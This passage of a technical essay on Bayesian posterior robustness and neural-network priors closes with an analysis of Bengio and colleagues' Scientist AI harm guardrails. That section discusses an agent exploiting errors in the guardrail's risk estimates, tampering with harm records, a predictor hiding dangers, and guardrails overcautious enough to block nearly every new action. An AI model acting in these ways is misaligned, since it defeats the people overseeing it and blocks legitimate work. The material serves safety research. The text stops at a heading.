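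Requiring a small KL divergence between the two versions of a hypothesis would not have prevented the reversal in the ten-measurement example either. The divergence of the altered low hypothesis from the original is only about 0.00004 nats, because KL divergence is an average and new measurements rarely fall in the gap. On the observed data, the altered hypothesis's log-likelihood is 27.6 nats lower than the original's.

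Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, therefore measures changes at the observed data. Let L(θ) be the likelihood of those data, scaled so that the best hypothesis has L = 1, and let $\tilde L$ be the altered likelihood, which on this scale also stays at or below 1. Let Z be the prior average of L, known as the evidence. Then

$$\text{total variation between the posteriors}\ \le\ \frac1Z\;E_{\text{prior}}\left|\ln L(\theta)-\ln\tilde L(\theta)\right|.$$

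In the ten-measurement example, Z is about one half. If the log-likelihoods change by 0.01 on average, the posterior can move by at most 0.02 in total variation. The gap changes them by 13.8 on average, so the bound is 27.6, which rules nothing out because total variation never exceeds 1. Sprungk's theorem and the brittleness theorems are compatible because the same alteration is tiny in total variation but huge in log-likelihood.

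Sprungk also shows that changing the prior by a distance d in total variation moves the posterior by at most 2d/Z. The evidence Z usually shrinks as data accumulate, so this bound weakens. For example, we can change the spun coin's flat prior by removing the probability from an interval of width 0.001 centred on 0.56. The table is calculated for data in which 56% of the spins come up heads.

| Spins | Change in the posterior | Sprungk's bound |
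|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 25,000 | 13% | 25% |
| 2,500,000 | 89% | no restriction |

The altered prior rules out the true value, so the data don't override it. The practical harm is slight, since the posterior only moves to the edges of the removed interval, 0.0005 away. Sprungk finds that sensitivity also grows under Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the probability moves.

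Sprungk's upper bounds show only that a more concentrated posterior can be more sensitive. The lower bounds in Cvetković and Lie (2025), *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, show that sensitivity to changes in the likelihood or the prior generally increases as the evidence falls towards zero.

Small changes in the data are less of a threat. Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, proves that the posterior depends continuously on the data in a large class of models. A model qualifies if its data are finite-dimensional and it adds ordinary Gaussian noise to the output of some function, even a black-box function in software. Gaussian noise also prevents narrow gaps, because it spreads each hypothesis's predictions over the width of the noise. An analyst who is confident about the noise can therefore exclude the alterations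 that the brittleness theorems rely on, but the theorems still apply to any uncertainty about the noise itself.

### How brittleness differs from inconsistency

Inconsistency concerns what happens as data accumulate while the prior and the truth stay fixed, whereas brittleness concerns what happens when the model changes while the data stay fixed. A smooth, well-specified model with a few parameters can be consistent at every truth and still satisfy the conditions of the first brittleness theorem. Freedman's die priors are inconsistent even though no one alters them after seeing the rolls.

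In *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2014) connect the two ideas. They treat the data as random and ask how much a small change to the prior matters in large samples. The change doesn't depend on the data, so the main objection to the earlier theorems doesn't apply. They find that consistency can make inference fragile.

Suppose that a coin is fair, but one observer is certain that its chance of heads is 0.6. A second observer assigns a probability of one billionth to the coin being fair and the rest to 0.6. The total variation distance between their priors is one billionth. The evidence for fairness grows by about 0.02 nats per toss, so it typically offsets the second observer's initial odds after about 1,000 tosses. After 2,000, the second observer is typically almost certain that the coin is fair, while the first still forecasts heads with probability 60%.

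In a comment on the update, the statistician Christian Hennig asked why this should worry a Bayesian, who can avoid priors that exclude a serious candidate for the truth. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that avoiding such priors works if the model is well-specified, its parameter set is closed and bounded, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood. But they answered that if the model is misspecified, even a smooth and sensible prior is fragile, because adding a tiny probability for the omitted truth changes the limit.

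The second observer's change of mind is what Bayesian learning should produce, so this fragility is no reason to prefer the first observer's prior. But the fragility does mean that an analyst who is unsure whether the model contains the truth can't assume a tiny difference between priors is harmless.

The same difficulty affects computation. Many programs approximate the posterior by simulation and then use the approximation as the prior for the next batch of data. The usual guarantees bound the simulation error in total variation at best, which doesn't ensure that later posteriors will be accurate. Owhadi and Scovel show that small changes to the prior in KL divergence are safe in large samples, but controlling the simulation error in KL divergence is much harder. Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models, or data recorded at a fixed, limited resolution, which can make inference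 robust but gives up some consistency. Coarsened posteriors similarly give up some consistency for robustness.

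## Neural-network priors: convergence rates and actual behaviour

A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its function, and updates that prior by Bayes' theorem to get a posterior. Since 2018, statisticians have proved that several such posteriors converge on the true function at nearly the best possible rate. Experiments with real networks have been less encouraging. For large networks, a computer can only approximate the posterior.

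### From weights to functions

A small network with one input and k units computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{k} a_m\,\max(0,\;u_m x+b_m).$$

The function max(0, t) is called a ReLU. Each unit contributes a line with one bend, so f is a chain of straight segments with up to k bends. A deep network feeds the outputs of one layer of units into the next.

A prior on the weights implies a prior on functions, which can be quite different from the one the analyst intended. If all the weights are independent standard normal variables, f(0) has mean 0 and variance k/2, where k is the number of hidden units. With 1,000 units its standard deviation is about 22, so outputs in the tens are typical under the prior, although hardly any weight is larger than 3. Dividing the output weights by √k keeps the standard deviation at 0.71 for any network width.

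Different weights can also give the same function. Doubling $u_m$ and $b_m$ and halving $a_m$ leaves the function unchanged, and so does renumbering the units, which can be done in about $10^{2{,}567}$ ways for 1,000 units. The posterior therefore can't single out one setting of the weights, and the theorems are about convergence to the true function.

### The convergence theorems

The standard problem is regression with normal noise. The true function has d inputs and smoothness β, on the same scale as α in the earlier contraction rates. No method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for all such functions.

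To show that a network posterior achieves this rate, one first finds a network close to the true function and then checks that the prior gives enough probability to its neighbourhood. Suppose a network with 30 weights stays close enough as long as each weight lies in an interval holding 0.1% of its prior probability. The neighbourhood then has prior probability $10^{-90}$, whose negative logarithm is about 207 nats. The prior-mass condition for contraction requires this number to be at most about $n\varepsilon^2$, so an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires roughly 20,700 observations. Many of the theorems are about tempered posteriors, with a learning rate $\eta$ below 1, because these need no separate limit on the model's complexity.

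Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, proved the first such result for deep ReLU networks. Their prior gives each weight some chance of being exactly zero and otherwise draws it uniformly between −1 and 1. The number of layers grows like ln n. Their first theorem requires knowing β to choose the width and the number of nonzero weights. Their second removes this requirement by placing priors on those two quantities, and the posterior achieves the best rate up to a logarithmic factor. The posterior also gives vanishing probability to networks much larger than that rate requires. The theorems assume that β is smaller than d, that the noise variance is known and that the true function stays within a known bound. They measure error only at the training inputs.

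Searching over which weights are zero takes a lot of computing time, and most practitioners put a standard normal prior on every weight. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (Kong and Kim, 2024) covers that case. Previously known approximations by fully connected networks needed ever larger weights for greater accuracy, but a normal prior gives large weights very little probability, so Kong and Kim constructed approximations whose weights stay within a fixed bound. Their theorem applies to the ordinary posterior and to nearly any prior whose density is positive everywhere, but the width they prescribe depends on β.

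Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, avoid having to know β by using a network that is deliberately too wide, with about √n units per layer. Each weight is a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy, multiplied by a tiny scale factor. With 10,000 observations, the factor is below $2\times10^{-37}$. A Cauchy weight can still reach size 1 with probability about $10^{-37}$, or $e^{-85}$, whereas for a normal weight with the same scale the probability is about $10^{-10^{73}}$. The heavy tails therefore allow a few weights to become large to fit the data while the rest stay near zero. The main theorems cover tempered posteriors with any η below 1. Castillo and Egels also prove a version for η = 1, but it needs a special prior on the noise variance, and they conjecture that this prior is unnecessary.

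In all three cases the prior changes with the sample size, so the theorems don't describe someone who starts with one prior and keeps updating it. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, show that a single fixed prior can achieve nearly the best rate. Their prior draws the width at random, for example with probability $2^{-k}$ for width k, and then draws the weights from normal, uniform or Student distributions. So far the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, smoothness up to 1 and tempered posteriors. The bound on squared error also requires cutting off extreme outputs at a level estimated from the data.

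Their simulations show that a good convergence rate doesn't guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates. They fitted two curves, each with a sharp notch. In the examples they display, with 1,024 and 4,096 observations, none of the 95% intervals at the notch contains the true value.

Other recent work extends the theory to new problems. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) deals with functions whose smoothness varies from place to place, and *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (2026) explains how to extend results for heavy-tailed priors to density estimation. *Posterior Concentration of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Elliptic PDEs* (2026) and *Operator-Split Bayesian Learning for Elliptic PDEs with Unequal Interior and Boundary Data* (2026) both study networks that solve differential equations. The second builds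 on Kong and Kim's theorem.

### How much data the rates require

The best possible rate can still be extremely slow. The table is for β = 2 and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Inputs | Squared error shrinks like | Value at a million observations | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-4/5}$ | 0.00002 | 2.4 times as much |
| 4 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 | 4 times |
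| 20 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 0.1 | 64 times |
| 100 | $n^{-1/26}$ | 0.59 | 67 million times |
| 1,000 | $n^{-1/251}$ | 0.95 | $2^{251}$, or about $4\times10^{75}$, times |

A small photograph has more than 1,000 inputs, so smoothness alone can't explain how any method learns from images.

Constants and logarithmic factors weaken these guarantees further. Polson and Ročková's bound on the number of nonzero weights contains the factor $(\beta+1)^{2d}$, which for $\beta = 2$ is 6,561 with four inputs and about $10^{954}$ with 1,000. Kong and Kim's rate for the unsquared error includes a power of $\ln n$ greater than 2. With four inputs and a million observations, $n^{-1/4}$ is about 0.03, but the logarithmic factor exceeds 190. These are upper bounds that come from the proof techniques, and actual errors may be far smaller, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

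Much faster rates are possible if the true function is built up in stages from simpler ones, a case studied by Kong and Kim and by Castillo and Egels. For example, 1,000 inputs might go in groups of four into 250 functions, whose outputs go in groups of four into 63 more, and so on until a single output remains after five stages. If every component is a function of four variables with smoothness 2, the squared error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as it would with only four inputs, so quadrupling the data halves it. With Castillo and Egels's prior, the analyst doesn't need to know how the inputs are grouped.

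The slowest component determines the rate. If one component irreducibly combines 100 variables and is no smoother than the rest, it again takes 67 million times as much data to halve the error. Kong and Kim motivate the assumption with images, where edges and textures make up objects and objects make up scenes. This hierarchy makes a staged structure plausible, but it doesn't show that each stage combines only a few variables or that the components are smooth.

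Castillo and Egels obtain similar gains when the function is rough in only a few directions, or when the inputs all lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of possible inputs, as photographs might among all arrangements of pixels. In the second case, the guarantee covers only new inputs from the same surface. More generally, these theorems bound the error at the training inputs or averaged over the distribution those inputs came from.

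### Cold posteriors

Posteriors with η below 1 are easier to handle in theory, but in practice networks often seemed to need η above 1. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) used careful simulation to draw networks from the posterior. These networks gave systematically worse predictions than simpler methods, including a single network trained in the usual way. Raising the posterior to a power 1/T, with a "temperature" T well below 1, improved the predictions significantly. At T = 0.1, each observation counts ten times, and the prior also becomes sharper. The effect appeared in a classifier of small photographs and in one that judged film reviews. Wenzel and colleagues questioned the value of better approximations to the posterior if the true posterior is poor.

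One possible answer was that the simulations hadn't reached the true posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is more accurate but needs far more computation, on the same two tasks. For film reviews, the ordinary posterior at T = 1 predicted better than a combination of 50 separately trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues traced the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped or cropped copies of the training images, because the effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Augmentation doesn't fit the usual likelihood, because ten versions of one photograph are neither one observation nor ten independent ones.

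Laurence Aitchison proposed a different cause of the cold posterior effect. Benchmark datasets are unusually clean, since their makers often keep an image only if several people agree on its label. If three people label an image independently and each picks the right label with probability p, all three do so with probability p³. A likelihood that uses p instead of p³ gives that label about a third of the weight it should have, and setting the temperature T to 1/3 would correct this. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that such curation can explain only part of the effect.

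The prior is a third possible explanation for the cold posterior effect. Castillo and Egels describe experiments by Vincent Fortuin and colleagues in which weights became heavy-tailed during ordinary training, which suggests that a normal prior describes them poorly. The effect tended to vanish with heavy-tailed priors, but *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) reports that it persists in some cases even with a different prior.

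These explanations are compatible. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of the three factors alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* adds that, whatever the cause, the effect occurs only if the ordinary posterior underfits. A posterior can underfit because its prior is too restrictive. Suppose a weight has a standard normal prior and a true value of 5, and ten observations with noise variance 1 average exactly 5. The posterior mean is 4.55. Tempering by counting each observation ten times raises it to 4.95. A better prior would also bring the mean closer to 5, without tempering, and *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explores that option for neural networks.

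The cold posterior effect therefore looks like a symptom of a wrong likelihood or prior rather than a general defect of network posteriors. Misspecification can require giving the data either less weight or more. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, η had to be below 1 because the posterior favoured hypotheses with far too little noise. A network trained on carefully checked labels may instead assume too much noise, in which case the data should get more weight.

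### Inputs unlike the training data

Accurate sampling also revealed a failure that had not shown up with cruder methods. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did badly on inputs that differ from the training data, worse even than a single network trained in the usual way. Many researchers had expected Bayesian networks to cope well with such inputs, because averaging over many networks should make the forecast more cautious.

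Their explanation concerns directions in which the training inputs don't vary. Suppose 100 pixels near the edge of an image are black (value 0) in every training example. The weights attached to them have no effect on the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior, however many images there are. A conventional point estimate sets these weights to zero, the most probable value under the prior, whereas a draw from the posterior gives them random values.

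The random weights do no harm while the pixels stay at zero. If noise raises all 100 pixels to 0.5 and the weights have standard normal priors, they add a random error with standard deviation 5 to a unit's input. In a simple classifier where the other pixels give the right answer a probability of 95%, the posterior average falls to about 71%, and 28% of posterior draws give the wrong answer. In a deeper network the errors needn't average out. A ReLU unit that should receive 0 and output 0 now outputs 2 on average, because it passes on positive errors and replaces negative ones with 0.

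Wide uncertainty is reasonable here if the new pixels carry information that was missing from training. If they are only noise, the prior should have reflected that, but a standard normal prior on every weight implies that each pixel probably matters. Izmailov and colleagues propose priors that keep weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. These priors remove the problem for noise of that kind, but they rely on an assumption that can't be tested with the training data.

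The convergence theorems are consistent with this. In the example, the posterior can converge on the true function for images with black edges without providing any information about the function on other images. Even with more data from the same source, the weights on the edge pixels would keep their prior distribution.

### When the computer can't reach the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires too much computation for most networks, and Castillo and Egels expect current sampling methods to become infeasible for very large ones. The usual substitute is a variational approximation, the member of a simpler family of distributions that maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

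Chérief-Abdellatif (2019), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning*, proves that for a sparse prior like Polson and Ročková's, a variational approximation to the tempered posterior converges at the same rate as the tempered posterior. The error is measured over new inputs as well as the training inputs. Castillo and Egels prove the corresponding result for heavy-tailed weights, even though their approximation treats all the weights as independent.

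Chérief-Abdellatif's bound on the expected squared error has three parts. One depends on how well the best network in the model approximates the true function, and another on the number of weights the data have to determine. The third is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\eta(1-\eta)}\times\frac{\text{expected shortfall of the ELBO}}{n},$$

where σ² is the noise variance and the shortfall is the gap between the best possible score and the one the computer reached. With σ² = 1, η = 1/2 and 10,000 observations, a shortfall of 1,000 nats adds 0.8 to the bound, nearly as much as the variance of the noise. The ELBO of a network can have many local peaks, so it is hard to prove that an algorithm has found the highest, and without knowing the best score one can't calculate the shortfall.

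An approximation can also fail when the search succeeds. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, show this in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison. The analyst uses the ELBO to estimate the strength of the signal and the noise variance as well as the weights. At each step, the estimate of the noise variance is

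$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[(y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2+v_i\right],$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted function and $v_i$ is the approximate posterior's variance for f at the ith input. If the approximation makes $v_i$ too small, the noise estimate is too low, and the next fit follows the data too closely.

An example with two weights shows how $v_i$ can be wrong. Both inputs always equal 1, so the data depend only on the sum of the weights. The priors are standard normal, the noise variance is 1, and there are 100 observations. The exact posterior variance of the sum is 0.0100. A diagonal approximation gives 0.0198 because it treats the weights as independent, although their errors partly cancel. A low-rank approximation that keeps one direction of uncertainty gives 0.00005 because it makes the second weight an exact function of the first.

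With only two weights, these errors barely affect the noise estimate. Harvey and colleagues tested a model with 1,024 weights and 20 observations. The exact posterior fitted the data well, while the diagonal approximation underfitted and the low-rank one overfitted. They prove that each round of updates produces errors in these directions, compared with exact updates from the same starting point. Adding a diagonal part to the low-rank approximation turns the overfitting into underfitting. The overfitting can't come from a bad prior or likelihood, since all the methods used the same ones.

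Harvey and colleagues know of no one who uses the low-rank approximation by itself, though they suspect that a popular approximation for Gaussian processes overfits for the same reason. When they also estimated the prior variance from the data, the low-rank approximation no longer overfit, but the diagonal approximation, which is common in deep learning, underfit more. They expect both errors to shrink as data accumulate if the number of weights stays fixed, so their result doesn't contradict the convergence theorems.

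## A safety bound for AI built on posterior convergence

Some AI safety researchers want to use a Bayesian posterior to decide which actions an AI may take. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates hypotheses about what causes what and weights them by posterior probability. A neural network averages over these hypotheses to answer questions, such as how likely an action is to cause harm. One intended use is as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

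The proposal relies on the posterior because ordinary training can settle on one explanation when several fit equally well. If one of two equally good explanations implies that an action is harmless and the other implies that it is fatal, a conventionally trained network may adopt the first, whereas the posterior average gives a 50% chance of death. The prior favours short theories, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit of description, but allows theories of any length.

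Bengio and colleagues also argue that, with enough computing power, the network's answers converge to those of the exact posterior, even without more data. But the posterior itself gets closer to the truth only with more data. Freedman's and Barron's posteriors were already exact, so more computing power would not have improved them.

Averaging over theories can also understate a danger. Suppose ten theories fit the data equally well, and only the true one implies that an action is dangerous, with a 90% chance of harm. The average predicted chance of harm is then 9%. Bengio's 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests the stricter rule of rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into theorems, which assume that the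 class of theories is countable and contains the truth, and that the truth has positive prior probability.

### Independent data

For independent, identically distributed data, the rule uses a single cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Let p be a theory's posterior probability and h the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action. Let μ be the true theory and c the cautious one. By Doob's theorem, the posterior probability of μ tends to 1, so from some sample size N onwards it is larger than that of any other theory. Then

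$$p(\mu)\,h(c)\ \ge\ p(c)\,h(c)\ \ge\ p(\mu)\,h(\mu).$$

The first inequality holds because μ has the highest posterior probability, and the second because c has the largest product. Dividing by p(μ) gives h(c) ≥ h(μ), so after N observations the probability of harm under the cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability.

Before that point, the rule can underestimate the chance of harm. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 10% and predicts a 90% chance of harm, while a false theory has a posterior probability of 80% and predicts a 20% chance. Multiplying each theory's posterior probability by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.09 for the true theory and 0.16 for the false one, so the rule selects the false theory and reports a 20% chance of harm.

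The theorem doesn't give the value of N. If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe and a false rival takes only 100, the truth starts 900 bits (624 nats) behind. If the rival then loses 0.01 nats per observation, the truth needs about 62,000 observations to catch up, but nobody can calculate this number without knowing the truth. The theorem also requires that no two theories make the same predictions about the data. Two theories that agree about every observation but disagree about which outcomes are harmful keep their prior odds forever, so the true one may never become more probable than the false one.

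The rule can also be far too cautious after N. If the truth has a posterior probability of 99% and predicts a 0.5% chance of harm, the product of the two is just under 0.005. A theory with a posterior probability of 1% that predicts certain harm has a larger product, 0.01, so the rule gives a 100% chance of harm.

### Dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent. The posterior may then fail to converge on the truth even if the truth has positive prior probability. For example, suppose the truth gives the first observation a probability of 1%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything that follows. If that observation occurs, the odds of the truth against the rival fall by a factor of 100, and later observations don't change them.

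Bengio and colleagues show that such falls are rare. Let $w_t$ be the truth's posterior probability after t observations. For the next observation z, let μ(z) be the probability under the truth and m(z) the probability under the posterior predictive distribution. Bayes' theorem multiplies $w_t$ by μ(z)/m(z), so it multiplies $1/w_t$ by m(z)/μ(z). Averaging over observations from the truth gives

$$E\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right]=\frac{1}{w_t}\sum_z \mu(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{\mu(z)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{w_t},$$

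where the sum covers the observations that are possible under the truth. The reciprocal of the truth's posterior probability therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Suppose the true theory is that a coin is fair, the only rival gives heads an 80% chance, and each has posterior probability one half, so the reciprocal is 2. Heads raises it to 2.6 and tails lowers it to 1.4, and the average is still 2.

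Ville's inequality limits how high such a quantity can ever climb. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a stock whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, an investor could buy the stock, sell it at that price and make a profit on average, which is impossible. For any δ between 0 and 1, it follows that

$$P\left(w_t<\delta\,w_0\ \text{ for some } t\right)\ \le\ \delta.$$

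With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the truth's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all theories ranked above it. Since the combined probability can't exceed 1, the guardrail keeps every theory with a posterior probability of at least α. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory. In that case, the highest probability of harm among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, at every time and for every action. Unlike the bound for independent data, this one has no waiting period.

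Bengio and colleagues point out that this rule could also help prevent tampering. One theory might take "harm" to mean that harm has occurred, and another that someone has recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, so their relative odds don't change. With a small enough α, both are likely to pass, and if the first theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeded, the false records would count as evidence for the second theory.

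### How small the threshold has to be

If the true theory is 1,000 bits long, its prior probability is about $2^{-1000}$, or $10^{-301}$. A guarantee that holds with 99% probability then needs an α of about $10^{-303}$.

A threshold this low excludes almost no theory that the data haven't refuted. Suppose a theory matches the truth except that it predicts, say, a disaster from an action nobody has tried. It fits all the data as well as the truth does. If the exception takes k extra bits to describe, the theory's posterior probability stays at $2^{-k}$ times that of the truth, however much data arrive. The last column of the table gives the longest exception a theory can have and still pass the threshold when the truth has nearly all of the posterior probability.

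| Length of the true theory | α must be below (δ = 0.01) | Longest exception that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | $10^{-5}$ | 16 bits |
| 100 bits | $8\times10^{-33}$ | 106 bits |
| 1,000 bits | $9\times10^{-304}$ | 1,006 bits |
| 1,000,000 bits | $10^{-301{,}032}$ | 1,000,006 bits |

At 8 bits per character, 1,006 bits can encode a 125-character sentence. For almost any new action, one could write a sentence of that length predicting a disaster, so a guardrail that applied the rule exactly would block nearly every new action.

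An operator could raise α, but the guarantee would then cover only simpler truths. With α = $10^{-6}$ and δ = 0.01, the truth's prior probability must exceed $10^{-4}$, which limits it to theories of at most 13 bits. The limit is this strict partly because the guarantee applies from the start, when the truth has only its prior probability. After enough data, a much larger α may be safe, but the theorem doesn't specify when.

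Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They accept that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm however large the dataset is. As a possible remedy, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. A demonstration would refute theories that predict disaster from the demonstrated action, but not similar theories about other actions.

### The exploding bandit

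Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated bandit game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. Each reward is the number of the chosen arm's features that are on a hidden list, plus normal noise with variance 1. The agent starts with a uniform prior over the 1,024 possible lists. It favours arms with high expected rewards but still chooses partly at random. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 turns and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

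Each guardrail rejects an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit C. The researchers compared the two proven rules with a guardrail that uses the posterior average and one that uses the true probability, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. They ran 10,000 episodes for different values of C.

The results show a trade-off between deaths and reward. With α close to 0, the rule for dependent data rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and reward were low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, so deaths were frequent, and reward rose until the agent was dying too early to collect it. At intermediate values, the rule performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as conservative as the first rule at low α. Even the cheating guardrail had many deaths at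 C = 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The theorem covers only the most conservative settings. With 1,024 equally probable lists, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. In a separate test with no rejections or explosions, the rule with a large α overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires. But it usually underestimated the risk for arms with a true risk of 50%, so the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous arms.

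The game shows how the rules behave when the true theory is one of 1,024 candidates and the computer can calculate the posterior exactly. It doesn't test what happens when the true theory isn't among the candidates.

### When the truth is not on the list

A countable class avoids Freedman's problem only because the exact truth has positive prior probability. Including theories close to the truth is not enough. In the simplified version of Freedman's die, for example, the posterior converges on the wrong distribution Q. If any roll other than 1 causes harm, the true probability of harm is 75%, but the cautious theory becomes Q, under which the probability is 25%.

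Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is delicate for uncountable classes, and they give an example with two wrong models of a coin in which the posterior never settles. But they also state, without proof, that their convergence result can be adapted to misspecified models by replacing the truth with the set of KL-closest theories, whose combined posterior probability would then tend to 1.

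This does not hold in general. In Grünwald and Langford's classification example, the good classifier's posterior probability tends to zero even though the data are independent. Allowing only a few noise rates, such as 3% and 10%, makes the class countable, but the failure remains.

The claim holds for finite classes. It also holds for a countably infinite class with a single closest theory if no mixture of theories is closer to the truth than that theory. Under that condition, Grünwald and van Ommen's reweighting produces a well-specified model without tempering, and Doob's theorem applies to that model.

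The class of all programs that compute probabilities has an advantage here because a mixture of two such programs is another program, so if some program is closest, no mixture can be closer. But there may be no closest program. If a coin's chance of heads is a number that no program can compute, longer programs can approximate it ever more closely. A practical system can also search only a limited set of theories, which may not include the necessary mixtures.

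The safety bound can fail even where the claim is true. In the die example, Q is the KL-closest theory, since all the others have infinite KL divergence from the truth. The posterior converges on Q, as the claim requires, but the guardrail still understates the risk by a factor of three.

Looking for the most cautious theory gives some protection in Grünwald and Langford's example. The leading classifiers guess independently on hard cases, so if an action is harmful, some of them will probably predict harm. The protection fails in the variant where all the bad classifiers share a mistake. Suppose they all mislabel the same 3% of cases as safe. The leading classifiers would assign those cases about a 3% chance of harm. The good classifier would assign them a 90% chance, but its posterior probability would be too small to affect the result.

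### Approximation and the 2026 safety case

The theorems also assume that the guardrail has access to the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using them in practice, including estimating the posterior, searching it for a cautious theory while the system is running, and turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. They suggest training neural networks in advance to do the first two quickly. A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, so they hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, much as people imagine specific ways an action could go wrong. They also ask how to keep an agent from finding and exploiting errors in the network's risk estimates.

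Bengio considers missing theories the most serious kind of error. Including a false theory can make the guardrail too cautious, but omitting a plausible one can make it confidently wrong about harm. Sampling from the network doesn't reveal the omission, because the network almost never generates theories to which it gives tiny probabilities. He proposes deliberately exploring unlikely theories and making sure the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. Existing theories would also get a high prior probability, because citing a paper is a very short way to describe a theory. Covering the literature would help with dangers that people have already thought of, but identifying new ones would depend on the exploration.

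LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, released a formal safety case for Scientist AI in July 2026. It addresses a different risk, that training might produce a predictor that hides dangers to bring about some harmful outcome. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. But they say neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

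A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, computed under the exact posterior, by more than a set amount. If the posterior fails to capture a hazard, a predictor that copies it perfectly can still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, and they exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data. They assume that the class contains a correct model because of how much natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

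Unlike the earlier rules, the guardrail in the safety case uses the predictor's estimate of the average over theories instead of searching for a cautious theory. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. Log-odds are sensitive to changes in small probabilities, which partly makes up for the averaging. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer. The true theory has a posterior probability of 1% and implies that releasing the answer would raise the chance to 50%, while all the other theories predict no change. The average then rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%, but the log-odds rise by 1.8, enough for a strict guardrail to withhold the answer. If the true theory's posterior probability were one in a million, the log-odds would rise by only 0.0005, and the guardrail would almost certainly release the answer. The 2024 rule with a threshold of $10^{-303}$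 would block it, but would also block nearly every other answer.

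## What a finite sample can certify about a world model

Posterior consistency is a property of the limit of infinite data. For each truth that a convergence theorem covers, the posterior is nearly right beyond some sample size, but that size depends on the unknown truth. An operator who must decide whether to trust a world model after a million observations needs a guarantee that holds at a million observations. The harm bound for dependent data holds at every sample size, but only if the truth is among the hypotheses. Guarantees that don't need a true hypothesis cover much less.

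### Convergence with no deadline

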